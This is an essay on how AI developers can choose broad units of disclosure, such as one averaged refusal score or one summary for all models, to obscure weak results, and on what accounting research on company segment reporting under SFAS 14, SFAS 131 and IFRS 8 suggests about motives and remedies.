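# How AI developers can choose the unit of disclosure to hide bad results, and what company segment reporting shows about preventing it

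## What a unit of disclosure is and why the choice matters

Governments in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to publish facts about their models, such as what data they trained on and what their safety tests found. Somebody has to choose the *unit of disclosure*, which is the thing for which the developer must give a separate figure or description, such as one model, one dataset or one test. *Granularity* is how finely the developer divides the whole into units, and *aggregation* means reporting several units together as one. Companies have faced the same choice for half a century when they split their accounts among their lines of business, and accounting researchers have measured how they use it.

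Suppose a company runs two businesses. One earns 100 this year and the other loses 40, so the company correctly reports a profit of 60. A reader who sees only the 60 cannot tell this company from one with two businesses earning 30 each, and has no reason to ask why the managers keep the losing business open. Next year the good business earns 110 and the bad one loses 50. The company again correctly reports 60, and the reader cannot see that the loss grew by a quarter.

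Suppose a developer tests how often its model refuses dangerous requests. The model refuses 98 of 100 requests about weapons and 62 of 100 requests for help breaking into computers, and the developer publishes one refusal score, 80%. That score hides the weaker result, just as a shared score would hide the difference between a large model that refuses 98% of the time and a cheaper version that refuses 62% of the time. Unlike total profit, which is a sum, an average percentage depends on how many requests of each type the developer chose to test. With 900 weapons requests and 100 hacking requests, the same model with the same weakness would score 94.4%.

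### How companies divide their results

A listed company publishes one set of accounts for the whole group. A note to those accounts, called the *segment note*, breaks the main figures down by part of the business. Analysts and fund managers read it because the parts differ in growth, profitability and risk, which makes the group hard to value from its totals alone.

US rules have divided companies into segments in two ways. SFAS 14, the 1976 standard, divided a company by industry: a segment was a product or service, or a group of related ones, sold mainly to outside customers. In 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting standards, replaced it with SFAS 131, now cited as ASC 280. The SEC's *Segment Reporting*, the release that brought the US securities regulator's own rules into line, explained that companies often judge their operations by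 criteria that have little to do with products. SFAS 131 therefore starts from the *operating segment*, a part of the company that can earn revenue and incur expenses, that has its own financial figures, and whose results are regularly reviewed by the *chief operating decision maker*, the person or group who allocates resources among the parts. This principle, called the *management approach*, is meant to show outsiders the same division of the company that its managers use. Managers also choose how to measure profit, because SFAS 131 requires a profit figure for each segment but does not define profit.

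A company may combine similar operating segments, and must then show separately in the note those that pass a size test, generally a tenth of combined revenue, profit or assets. These are its *reportable segments*. The rest go into a *residual category*, the "all other" line. Two further duties limit this freedom. The company must publish a *reconciliation*, which shows how the parts add up to the totals in the accounts. If it reorganises and its segments change, it must also restate (*recast*) earlier periods using the new segments, unless that is impracticable.

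The comparison with AI is weakest on reconciliation. In the two-business example, an auditor has checked the total of 60, so if the company shows only a segment earning 100, any reader can subtract and find a loss of 40 somewhere. AI disclosures mostly have no such total. Test scores don't add up to one. For training data, EU law requires a public summary of training content for each general-purpose AI model (a *training-data summary*). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, the short chunks into which developers cut text. That is the top band on the official form, and it has no upper limit. OpenAI gave no size for any single source it described, so readers have neither an exact total nor the sizes of the parts to subtract from it.

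Accountants' findings about why managers merge units should therefore apply fairly well to AI developers, since people can want to hide a bad result or keep a secret whether or not the figures are financial. Remedies that make the parts add up to an audited total will work only where the drafter of an AI rule first creates a total.

### What investors complain about

Few readers of segment notes are satisfied with them. *Segment Disclosures* (2018) reports a survey by the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, which received about 225 responses from its members. Three quarters of respondents rated segment figures very important to their analysis, and nine in ten thought them at least as important as figures for the whole company. Only 13.4% were satisfied with the segment disclosures they received, and none were very satisfied.

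The CFA Institute said that professional investors typically worry about over-aggregation. Among survey respondents, 65.1% agreed that companies' segments were too coarse for a meaningful valuation, and 68.5% wanted companies to break up what they report under "other". Only 21.7% wanted every operating segment shown separately, while 57.1% would let companies merge segments if they also disclosed something about the merged segments, such as their number, profit margins or range of revenues.

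These results call for caution because the respondents would like more data, do not pay to produce it, and volunteered for a questionnaire that took nearly 25 minutes. More of them (82.4%) objected to a different problem with the choice of unit than objected to coarseness: companies may divide themselves either by product or by region, which makes two companies hard to compare. Wanting finer figures is also not evidence that companies are hiding something, and only 49.0% thought that companies were merging segments with dissimilar characteristics. The institute suspected that this number was low because outsiders cannot easily judge how managers use the information. That is a fair explanation, but it means we cannot tell from the survey how much of the coarseness is deliberate.

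The institute's leading example, Amazon, is an odd one because the merged figures hid good news. Until 2015 Amazon did not publish the profit of Amazon Web Services, its cloud-computing business. Analysts could already estimate its sales roughly, but the profit surprised them, and a Bloomberg article that the institute quotes credited the disclosure with adding tens of billions of dollars to Amazon's market value.

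Accounting researchers distinguish two motives for merging units. Under the *agency cost motive*, managers hide a unit because it would show that they have performed badly. Under the *proprietary cost motive*, they hide it because competitors, suppliers or others could use the information against the firm. The second motive could lead a company to hide even a success, and it seems to fit Amazon's silence better, though only Amazon knows. Companies like to give this reason, but investors are skeptical of it, and 67.8% of the respondents thought that companies overstate competitive harm as an excuse for thin segment notes, even though shareholders would bear much of that harm if it were real.

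### The units in AI disclosure

An AI developer has more ways to divide what it reports than a company with two businesses, because it can group its models, its data and its tests separately.

| Unit of disclosure | What one entry covers | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything the company has released | Which system used which data |
| Model family | Several models, large and small, under one name | A weak small model beside a strong large one |
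| Model | Every version of that model | New training data in a later version |
| Version | One release | Different behaviour under different settings |
| Dataset | One collection, such as an archive of web pages | Which sites the pages came from |
| Web domain | One site | Whose work the site holds |
| Risk category | All the tests for one danger, such as help with biological weapons | One failed test among several passes |
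| Benchmark | One standard test | One type of question that the model gets wrong |

Rules now in force or soon to take effect concern most of these. In the EU, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the training-data summary, on a mandatory template. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission can fine a provider that publishes no summary up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An accompanying Code of Practice, which deals with other duties such as copyright policy, is voluntary. California's AB 2013 has required a summary of training datasets, on twelve topics,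 since 1 January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging it, and an appeal court heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision as of 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the duty stands. California's SB 53, which deals with the safety of the most powerful models, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and one in Illinois starts the same year.

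These rules mostly specify a unit of disclosure. The EU requires a summary for each model, though models may share one if its content would be identical. The Californian duty applies each time a developer releases a system, a service or a substantial modification of either, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. The wording still leaves developers some room to choose the unit, and OpenAI's filings show how much.

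For California, OpenAI posted its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a single short page covering all its publicly available systems. The page mentions "trillions of tokens" of data and lists public material, partners' data, users' data and synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generate. It doesn't show whether one system used a source that another did not. For the EU, OpenAI publishes a separate document for each of its main models. The seven-page document for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, and three earlier OpenAI models that wrote synthetic data for Astra. The two filings answer roughly the same question and may both be accurate, but the unit of disclosure is all the company's public systems in the first and a single model in the second.

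Even the European document is coarse in places. The form asks for the most relevant web domains, but OpenAI named none and described only kinds of site, such as academic repositories and government resources. It also stated that its account of the types and quantities of data covers later releases of the model as well as the first. Other developers may copy such choices. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many seemed to have been waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to file in California, and expected them to model their own disclosures on those two companies' filings.

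New York leaves the developer more freedom on safety results. The amended act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A *system card*, the report on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards that developers already publish with their models, meets this requirement. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The reporting clause does not require a separate result for each. The developer's own safety framework must describe when a modification is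 substantial enough to need a new report.

### Saying less without saying anything false

A developer that wants outsiders to know less can publish nothing, publish something false, or publish a true figure for a unit broad enough to hide a bad result.

Lawmakers can already act against missing or false disclosures. A missing EU summary is easy to notice, and the fine is large. New York's act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the full version for five years.

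None of these rules clearly prohibits the 80% refusal score. The developer published it on time, redacted nothing and did the arithmetic correctly. A New York official could argue that the score is misleading, but the act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and averaging test results is common. It is unclear how a court would rule. A drafter who wants the 62% figure published would do better to require it than to rely on a ban on misleading statements.

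True figures for badly chosen units are the subject from here on. Whoever drafts a rule against them, or judges a filing made under one, has to work through these matters:

- what a developer stands to gain by merging units, which tells a reader where to look;
- whether the basic unit should be a fixed category or the developer's own internal division;
- when several models may share one report;
- how big a dataset, site or other item must be before the developer has to name it;
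- how to stop developers from moving data or costs into whichever category shows least;
- what the unit should be for evaluation results;
- who checks the filings, against what, and with what penalty;
- who gets to see the full detail, and what showing it costs the developer.

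## Work out what a developer gains by merging units

Outsiders can work out what a company stood to gain by merging two units, and therefore which units are worth asking about, even though they can't see why it merged them. Economists' early theory, however, implied that companies could not hide results at all.

### Why silence should fail

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the argument separately in 1981, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. Suppose every company has a private number between 0 and 1 that measures how good its results are, with every value equally likely. A company may publish its number or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. Investors pay whatever they expect the number to be.

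If no company publishes, investors value each at the average, 0.5. Every company worth more than 0.5 therefore gains by publishing. Investors can work this out, so they conclude that a company that hasn't published is worth less than 0.5 and pay 0.25 for it. Companies worth between 0.25 and 0.5 then publish, investors pay only 0.125 for those that still haven't, and so on until only a company worth nothing has no reason to publish. Economists call this *unravelling*.

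For unravelling to be complete, investors must know that the company has the number, believe what it publishes and treat silence as bad news, and publishing must be free. The first condition often fails for AI developers, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer ran a given safety test. Silence may mean only that nobody ran one. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt alone lets companies with bad news pass for companies with no news.

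In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia assumes that publishing has a cost, c, for instance because a rival learns from it. Suppose companies' values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. (Verrecchia used a bell curve, but the reasoning is the same.) If companies with values below t keep quiet, investors pay t/2 for a silent company, because that is the average value of the silent group. A company with value t would end up with t − c by publishing, so it does equally well either way when t = 2c. Companies above 2c therefore publish and the rest keep quiet. With a cost of 0.1, a company at 0.3 publishes, because that leaves it with 0.2 and silence would bring only 0.1. A company at 0.15 keeps quiet. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company publishes.

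In this example, companies hide results only because of rivals, yet the ones that hide them are those with poor results. A poor result behind a merged figure is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that managers wanted to conceal a failure.

The pattern changes if the cost of publishing depends on the number. Suppose that publishing is free up to 0.8, but that a number above 0.8 attracts a new competitor and costs the company 0.6. Then only companies between about 0.43 and 0.8 publish. Those above and below that range keep quiet, and investors value them all at about 0.43, the average of the silent companies. A company at 0.9 would end up with only 0.3 if it published, so it does better by keeping quiet.

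### Why several units are easier to hide than one

Those companies each have one number to disclose. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm* (Arya, Frimor and Mittendorf, 2010) studies a firm that competes in several markets, and finds that unravelling still works for the firm as a whole but not necessarily for each segment.

Suppose a firm's two segments earn 100 in total. The usual unravelling prevents it from keeping the total secret. Rivals who see only the total will guess that each segment earned about 50. If the true figures are 70 and 30, the firm might like rivals in the first market to know about the 70, but rivals in the second market could then subtract and find the 30. A firm with 30 and 70 has the same problem in reverse. The split stays hidden because unravelling starts only if some firm gains by disclosing first, and no split is good news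 in both markets.

Arya and colleagues attach two conditions. The firm must be one that would have chosen secrecy before it knew its results, and its segments must be similar enough. If one market mattered far more to the firm than the other, good news there would presumably outweigh bad news in the other, and the firm would report the two separately.

The developer with the 80% refusal score is in much the same position. It would like to advertise its 98% on weapons, but the 80% is already public and there are equal numbers of requests of each type, so any reader could then work out the 62% on hacking. Customer pressure may well be enough to make developers publish an overall score. A drafter should not count on it to bring out the scores for each type of request, and should make the law require those.

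Rachel Hayes and Russell Lundholm reached a related result in *Segment Reporting to the Capital Market in the Presence of a Competitor* (1996). In their model, investors and a competitor read the same report, and the competitor uses it to decide which of the firm's activities to attack. The firm reports its activities separately when their results are similar and merges them when the results differ, so readers get the most detailed breakdown when it is least informative. A filing that gives nearly identical figures for many units therefore doesn't prove that an AI developer is being candid, because the developer may have chosen units that produce similar figures.

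### What the two motives predict

Under the agency cost motive, unlike the proprietary cost motive, managers fear shareholders and the board. We would expect them to hide units that do badly for their industry, especially in companies whose owners monitor managers loosely, and strong units whose profits prop up weak ones. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is an extreme case. *Managers' Segment Financial Reporting Choice* (Alfonso, Hollie and Yu, 2012) recounts the SEC's case against Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey. Early in 2001 Enron moved much of its retail energy business into its wholesale segment, which hid hundreds of millions of dollars of retail losses.

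Under the proprietary cost motive, managers fear rivals, so they would be expected to hide units that do well. They have the most to lose where profits are high now but newcomers could still enter.

The obvious test is to find the hidden units and see whether their results were good or bad. Those units are hard to find, so most researchers have relied on a change in the accounting rules. When a new standard forces companies to report in finer detail, the units that appear for the first time are the ones the companies had been merging.

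### Evidence that companies hide their best units

Before any such change, Harris (1998), in *The association between competition and managers' business segment reporting decisions*, studied which of a US company's industries were reported as segments under SFAS 14, the industry-based rule. Companies were less likely to report an operation separately when its industry was less competitive. Harris measured competition partly by how quickly unusual profits in an industry fade, and partly by concentration, the largest firms' share of the industry's sales.

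Later work casts doubt on the concentration result. *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2009) compared concentration figures calculated from Compustat, a database of listed companies, with US Census Bureau figures, which also count private companies, and found a correlation of only 13%. Even an accurate figure would be an ambiguous measure of competition, because two firms that share an industry can still compete for every customer. Harris's result on fading profits is the stronger part of the study because it does not depend on concentration.

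Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures and the effect of SFAS*, studied companies that had reported a single segment under SFAS 14 and had to report several under SFAS 131. Because these companies had to recast earlier years, Botosan and Stanford could see what the old reports had left out. The companies had been hiding profitable segments in industries less competitive than their main business, and there was no evidence that they had masked poor performance. The merged figures made them appear to trail their competitors when they did not, which would be odd if the managers' main worry was what shareholders thought of them.

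Two studies of companies reporting under non-American rules found similar results. In *The Relationship Between Competition and Business Segment Reporting Decisions* (2007), Nichols and Street examined companies under IAS 14 Revised, an international standard that used a version of the management approach. They found that companies with above-average earnings for their industry were less likely to disclose a business segment separately.

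Leung and Verriest (2019), in *Does location matter for disclosure?*, then used the January 2009 switch from that standard to its successor, IFRS 8, to study which countries or regions 1,277 listed European companies had been merging into larger ones. Each company had to restate the year before the switch, which gave two geographic breakdowns of the same company for the same year, one under each standard, so a change in the business could not explain the difference. They counted a region that appeared only in the restated version as one that managers had wanted to hide.

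The hidden regions were better places to do business, with more financial stability and lower credit risk. They also had lower barriers to entry, so a competitor who learned of the profits there could follow more easily. Both patterns were stronger where secrecy should matter more, such as in industries that spend heavily on research and development. This design has the advantage of measuring what rivals could do with the information without using concentration. However, some of the 1,277 companies may not have been keeping secrets, and may have merged regions simply because the old standard let them and nobody asked for more. That would not explain why the merged regions were the attractive ones.

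### Evidence that companies hide their worst units

Berger and Hann, in *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007), studied the same American rule change as Botosan and Stanford and reached a different answer. They hand-collected the segments that companies restated under SFAS 131 and compared them with the segments the same companies had published under SFAS 14. They then looked at each new segment's *abnormal profit*, which is its profit relative to what is normal for its industry. The new segments should have had high abnormal profits if managers had been protecting secrets (the proprietary cost motive), and low ones if managers had been hiding failures (the agency cost motive). The results supported the agency cost motive, since companies with serious agency problems had been withholding segments with low abnormal profits. The evidence on the proprietary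 cost motive was mixed.

*Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* (Hope and Thomas, 2007) examines the agency cost motive by looking at what managers do once outsiders can no longer see a unit's results. After SFAS 131 freed most American multinationals from having to publish earnings by geographic area, some stopped and others continued. Those that stopped then expanded their foreign sales faster than the others, at lower profit margins, and investors valued them less. The two groups had not differed in these ways before the change. This is consistent with managers building empires that shareholders would have objected to, though companies that already planned a risky expansion may also have been the most eager to stop reporting earnings by area.

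Alfonso and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They found that companies with higher agency costs were less likely to report any difference between total segment profit and company profit. They interpret a zero difference as a way to avoid showing detail. But a company can also get to zero by charging every cost to some segment, which arguably shows readers more.

### Looking inside the company

The evidence so far relies on inferring the hidden units from published accounts. *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting* (Bens, Berger and Monahan, 2011) uses better data, the figures that American companies report to the Census Bureau for each of their plants. The Bureau must keep these figures confidential, so managers have little reason to distort them to influence rivals or shareholders. The paper matches them to companies' published segments for 1,625 firm-years (one company in one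 year) from 1987, 1992 and 1997. It groups each company's plants by detailed industry code, calls each group a "pseudo-segment", and checks whether the company reported it separately or as part of a larger segment.

Companies were more likely to combine a pseudo-segment with others when reporting it separately would have carried higher agency costs or higher proprietary costs. There was evidence of both motives among companies that published several segments, but no evidence of the agency cost motive among those that published only one. Companies also merged more when their own characteristics and those of the pseudo-segment left more room for judgment under the rules. This finding matters most to people drafting rules, because room for judgment is the only one of these factors that a rule controls.

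This partly explains why Botosan and Stanford disagreed with Berger and Hann. Botosan and Stanford studied only companies that had published a single segment, and Bens and colleagues also found no companies in that group hiding failures. The bad results turned up at companies that already published several segments and merged another unit into one of them.

The pseudo-segments in the Census study are the researchers' own divisions, and a company may honestly run two industries as one business. The study also cannot show how much SFAS 131's management approach changed segment reporting, because all three of its years fall under SFAS 14. SFAS 131 applied only to periods beginning after 15 December 1997.

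For the years after the change, Wang's University of Kansas dissertation, *Three Essays on Segment Reporting*, collected 1,392 letters that SEC staff sent between August 2004 and July 2007 to question companies' segment notes. Wang counted a company as deficient only if it revised its filing or promised to. Deficient companies scored higher on measures of both proprietary and agency costs, and were less likely to need outside money soon. About half of the letters asked whether the company was showing enough segments. Proprietary and agency costs were most strongly associated with showing too few, while other errors mostly went with having a complicated business. Wang concluded that companies are more likely to merge segments on purpose than to make the other mistakes deliberately. This is a reasonable reading, although it rests on correlations and on the companies whose filings the SEC chose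 to query.

Huang, Wang and Etteredge (2011), in *Strategic revelation of differences in segment earnings growth*, studied the earnings that companies reported for their segments. Companies with higher proprietary or agency costs reported more similar growth rates across segments, while those that relied more on outside finance reported larger differences. This is close to what Hayes and Lundholm's model implies, and it suggests that a reader should check how similar the units' results are as well as how many units there are.

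### Why the two motives are hard to tell apart

The best-supported finding is that managers merge units more when they have something to gain by it. Researchers have found this in company accounts under American and international standards, in Census records and in the SEC's correspondence. Which motive matters more is much less certain, and the answer depends on the sample. Claims that rest mainly on industry concentration deserve little trust.

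It is hard to tell why a company merged two units, partly because the merger hides both. A company that earns 100 in one business and loses 40 in the other reports 60, which conceals the success from competitors and the failure from shareholders. When a new rule splits the two, a researcher who finds the profit will suspect proprietary costs, and one who finds the loss will suspect agency costs. The managers may have had either motive, both, or neither. A company that uses the profit to keep the losing business alive also has an agency reason to hide the profitable one.

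In Verrecchia's model, a company that fears only its rivals may still hide its worst results. Low profits behind a merged figure are therefore weaker evidence for the agency cost motive than high profits are for the proprietary cost motive. Low profits are stronger evidence for the agency cost motive when they occur in companies whose owners have trouble controlling managers, which is why Berger and Hann's result is useful.

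### What an AI developer would want to merge

An AI developer can have both of these motives and a third, the fear of being sued by copyright owners or by people whose data it used. This legal exposure fits a broad definition of proprietary costs, but it deserves separate treatment because it leads developers to hide different data. A developer that fears rivals will hide its most useful data, whereas one that fears lawsuits will hide data with an identifiable owner, even if that data turned out to be useless.

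| What the developer wants to hide | Units it would merge | Observation that points to this motive |
|---|---|---|
| A poor safety result (agency cost motive) | Risk categories, benchmarks, or a weak small model with a strong large one | It reported the unit separately in earlier releases, when the score was better |
| A valuable data source (proprietary cost motive) | A particular dataset into a general kind of data | It withholds the names even of sources that it has lawfully licensed |
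| Legal exposure over copyright or personal data | Web domains or datasets into a general kind; several models into one report | It names licensed and out-of-copyright sources but not the disputed ones |

Safety results are the easiest of the three to judge, because a rival can learn almost nothing from a refusal rate about how to build a model. A developer therefore has a weak case if it says it merged two refusal rates to avoid competitive harm. Its case is stronger if the detail would help attackers, for example by showing exactly which sort of request gets past the model, but it can usually publish the score without the requests.

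The agency cost motive doesn't fully apply to AI developers, though. In the accounting studies, managers hide failures from shareholders, who would like to know about them. Shareholders in an AI developer may be happy for a bad safety result to stay hidden, since much of the harm would fall on other people. The readers who want that result are customers and regulators. Huang and colleagues found that companies that need outside money reveal more, but a drafter should not assume that the same pressure will work on safety results.

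For data, the result on entry barriers is the most useful. The companies Leung and Verriest studied hid the places where a competitor could easily follow them. In AI, the equivalent is a data source that any developer could buy or collect but that few have thought of. Rivals gain much less from learning about a partner with an exclusive contract, and nothing from learning about a source that everyone already uses. If a developer names its exclusive partners but is vague about everything that others could copy, a plausible reason is that it wants to keep that information from rivals.

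Legal exposure leads developers to be vague about the same information as competition does, so these two motives are the hardest pair to separate. OpenAI's European summary, for example, names no web domains. A competitor or a publisher's lawyer could learn from a list of domains, and nothing in the summary shows which of them OpenAI had in mind, if either.

Changes in a developer's disclosures over time would be better evidence of its motives than any single filing. If a developer settles with a publisher and takes a licence, the legal risk from that source largely goes away, but the source's value to competitors remains. A developer that starts naming the source after the settlement was probably worried about the lawsuit. One that still refuses has some other reason, perhaps that other publishers would learn what their archives are worth and ask to be paid too. Personal data offers another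 check. If a developer is vague about a small dataset of medical forum posts that contributed little to the model, competitive value can hardly explain the vagueness.

A regulator can also offer to keep the detail confidential. A developer that fears only its rivals should accept. A developer hiding a poor safety result fears the regulator, and one at legal risk may fear that a court will order the regulator to hand over the records. So acceptance is fairly good evidence for the proprietary cost motive. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the developer may doubt that the regulator can keep a secret.

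All these checks need a comparison with how a developer reports when it has nothing to hide. Wang found that complicated businesses make more of the other kinds of error, which suggests that some coarse reporting comes from confusion. Developers also have good reason to fill in a new form with as little work as possible. A reader should therefore check whether the merged units differ from those the developer reports separately. If the merged units are no worse, no more valuable and no more contested, laziness is enough to explain the merging.

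OpenAI's two filings allow a crude version of Leung and Verriest's design, since they cover overlapping systems under a looser and a stricter rule. Only the filing under the stricter European rule names Common Crawl and the models that wrote synthetic data. Neither detail looks embarrassing, and developers' use of Common Crawl has been common knowledge for years, so convenience seems the most likely reason for the shorter filing. Neither filing lists the web domains, and comparing the two cannot reveal what both leave out. That would take the kind of data the Census Bureau gave Bens and colleagues, which here would be the developer's own internal list, collected for a purpose that gave the developer no reason to merge anything.

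## Choose the basic unit: a fixed category or the organisation's own divisions

The drafter of a disclosure rule can take the units from a developer's internal records or from a fixed set of categories that an outsider writes and applies to everyone. American accountants used fixed categories in SFAS 14 and switched to companies' internal divisions in SFAS 131, and researchers have measured the effects of the change.

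### How "industry" let companies report one segment

SFAS 14 told each company to divide itself by industry, but the company's own managers decided how wide an industry was, so the category was not fixed. A company that built computers, wrote software and lent customers the money to buy both could call all of it information technology. IBM reported a single segment. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) later complained that managers could put everything into one "very broadly defined industry segment" (quoted in Berger and Hann, 2003, *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*).

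According to the magazine CFO, FASB studied almost 7,000 public companies and found that about 75% claimed to operate in only one industry between 1985 and 1991. Many of those claims were probably honest, since a small company often does only one thing. But CFO said the old rule never satisfied analysts and investors. Companies still combined dissimilar businesses, often in ways that did not match the units managers discussed elsewhere.

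FASB decided to take the divisions from the company's own management reports. A company has less room to argue about which divisions report to its chief executive than about what counts as an industry, and it already produces the reports. *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits* (Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues, 2006) describes the 220 letters that FASB and its Canadian counterpart received about the draft they published in 1996. The investors and analysts who replied favoured the idea. Most of the managers who replied opposed it and predicted competitive harm. Matrix Service Company, for instance, warned that so much detail would show competitors virtually its whole pricing structure. Air Products raised a different problem, which was that it would report three segments under the draft instead of four, presumably because its internal divisions were broader than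 the industries it had been reporting.

### One year under two rules

Companies had to restate their last year under SFAS 14 to follow the new rule, so Berger and Hann could compare two versions of the same year. To isolate the rule's effect, they dropped the fifth of companies whose totals had changed for other reasons, such as a merger, which left 2,999 companies. They counted only lines of business. PepsiCo's new note showed four segments because it split both Frito-Lay and Pepsi-Cola into North American and international parts, but they counted these as two.

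Under SFAS 14, 664 of the companies (22%) reported more than one segment, compared with 1,207 (40%) under SFAS 131. Of all the companies, 23% reported more segments than before and fewer than 2% reported fewer. IBM went from one segment to seven. The number of loss-making segments rose by 45% while the total number of segments rose by 27%, so the newly reported segments lost money more often than those already reported.

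Of the 2,335 companies that had claimed a single segment, 1,792, or about three quarters, still reported one. But SFAS 131 leaves enough discretion that some of these companies may have kept merging segments.

Finer units can change a forecast even when the total stays the same. Suppose a company has two businesses with equal sales. The first earns 20 in an industry that isn't growing, and the second loses 10 in an industry that grows by 20% a year. If the company reports them as one segment, a reader sees a profit of 10 and forecasts 10 or 12 for next year, depending on which industry the company names. If it reports them separately, the reader forecasts a profit of 20 from the first and a loss of 12 from the second, for a total of 8.

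Berger and Hann made forecasts of this kind from both versions of the accounts. For companies that reported more segments, the finer data lowered the average earnings forecast from $3.59 a share to $2.77. The average error in the earnings forecasts grew from 7.5% of the share price to 8.9%, although the error in the sales forecasts shrank slightly. They suggest that the lack of a definition of profit may have cancelled the benefit of the finer division.

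Professional analysts, who can question managers and adjust what they hear, did better. For companies whose segments changed, the average error in analysts' earnings forecasts fell from 2.41% of the share price to 1.94%. For companies whose segments stayed the same, it went from 2.98% to 3.26%, a rise that could be due to chance. Analysts' sales forecasts did not improve reliably, probably because analysts already had a fair idea of each unit's sales, as they did with Amazon's cloud business, but lacked profit figures.

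Share prices suggest that investors knew less about the bad news than the good. Berger and Hann calculated what a trader who had the recast figures a year early would have earned by buying companies whose forecasts the figures raised and betting against those whose forecasts they lowered. The trader would have beaten comparable shares by 7% using earnings forecasts alone, and by 14% trading only when the earnings and sales forecasts agreed. Nearly all the gain came from betting against companies.

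They also compared each company's market value with what its parts would be worth as separate businesses. Companies that had already reported several segments traded at a discount of about 16%. Companies that had claimed one segment but turned out to have several traded at a discount of 7% before the new figures appeared and 20% afterwards. Investors had apparently suspected some of the truth before the new figures showed them the rest. The fall in value is consistent with either the agency or the proprietary cost motive.

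When one segment invests more than it earns, and the company as a whole does not have the same shortfall, the money must have come from the other segments. Under the new rule, these visible transfers rose from 1.6% of the average company's market value to 2.2%. Over the following year, companies cut their transfers by about half of the extra amount the rule had revealed. That would be a real gain from disclosure, but Berger and Hann warn that managers may have chosen segments and allocated costs so that transfers only seemed to fall. Unusually large transfers also tend to shrink on their own, and the study controls for this only indirectly.

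If the drafters of an AI disclosure rule change its unit, they should copy the overlap between the two segment reporting rules and require developers to report the same model under both the old unit and the new one. Outsiders could then see what the old unit had hidden. Without the overlap, they could not tell whether a change in the reported results came from the new rule or from the models.

### Companies that already reported several segments

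Most of the increase in the number of segments came from companies that had reported only one. Those that already reported several had, on average, about five times the total assets, and the count provides little information about them. Companies that had reported six or more segments reported fewer afterwards.

Ettredge and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the profit margins of each company's best and worst segments, which narrows when a company combines a good business with a bad one in the same segment. For companies with several segments under both rules, the median gap grew from 16 percentage points in 1994–1996 to 24 points in 1998–2000. The average grew from 70 points to 149, but a few segments with very large losses pulled it up. With every gap capped at 100 points, the average rose from 31 to 41. The gap widened even among the companies that had cut their number of segments,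 so a reader who only counted segments would have concluded that disclosure had got worse.

Unlike Berger and Hann, they compared different years, and the businesses themselves may have become more different in the late 1990s. So they used the margins of single-business companies in the same industries to estimate how far apart each company's own margins should be. Reported gaps followed these estimates more closely after the change, which suggests that the new notes were more accurate as well as more varied.

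Managers could still hide some results, though. Companies with unusually high profits reported narrower gaps between their segments' profits under SFAS 14, and this tendency was just as strong under SFAS 131. The paper's summary describes the effect of proprietary costs as smaller after the change, but its tests found no significant difference. Changing the unit can evidently reveal more about nearly every company without weakening the motive to hide among those with the most to protect.

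### What companies did with the new freedom

The management approach made companies harder to compare, because each one now bases its segments on its own organisation chart. In *Hidden Figures*, Cheng and Wang cite a count for 2017 in which 65% of segments were lines of business, 19% were regions and 16% mixed the two. Companies also measure segment profit differently. One of FASB's seven members voted against SFAS 131 largely because it let each company choose its own measure. The analyst Pat McConnell, whose professional body had proposed the management approach, said she had never imagined that FASB would drop the standard definitions.

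A figure that managers use may also be unsuited to what outsiders need. In Durney, Gee and Wiebe (2021), *Segment Profit/Loss and the Limitations of a “Management Approach”*, professional investors said they wanted segment profit figures that help predict future profits. Managers who constructed segment profit figures in an experiment cared instead about which items a segment's boss could control. In company accounts from 2003 to 2018, segment profit predicted future performance less well than the profit figures that the same companies prepared for investors.

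Companies could also manipulate the rule's central test from the start. A segment is whatever the chief operating decision maker regularly reviews, so a company can change what it must disclose by changing what that person receives. The Journal of Accountancy reported that some companies were waiting to see how others adopted the standard, hoping to find creative ways around parts of it. IAS Plus' *Implementation of a 'management approach' to segment definition* (2001) records that by 2001 Robert Bayless, then chief accountant of the SEC division that reviews company filings, was worried that too many companies had not responded adequately.

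Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how this can work within the rules. For 2017 it gave five figures for each of its two segments but left out their assets, saying that its decision maker did not use them. When the SEC asked which executives saw which figures, Alphabet replied that the decision maker was Larry Page, then its chief executive, who received weekly summaries of revenue and operating profit. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, had more detailed figures, but these did not count because he was not the decision maker. Cheng and Wang, who describe the case, accept that the explanation may be true, but outsiders have almost no way to check it. Volcano Corp. went further and disclosed only revenue, saying that it judged its segments by nothing else.

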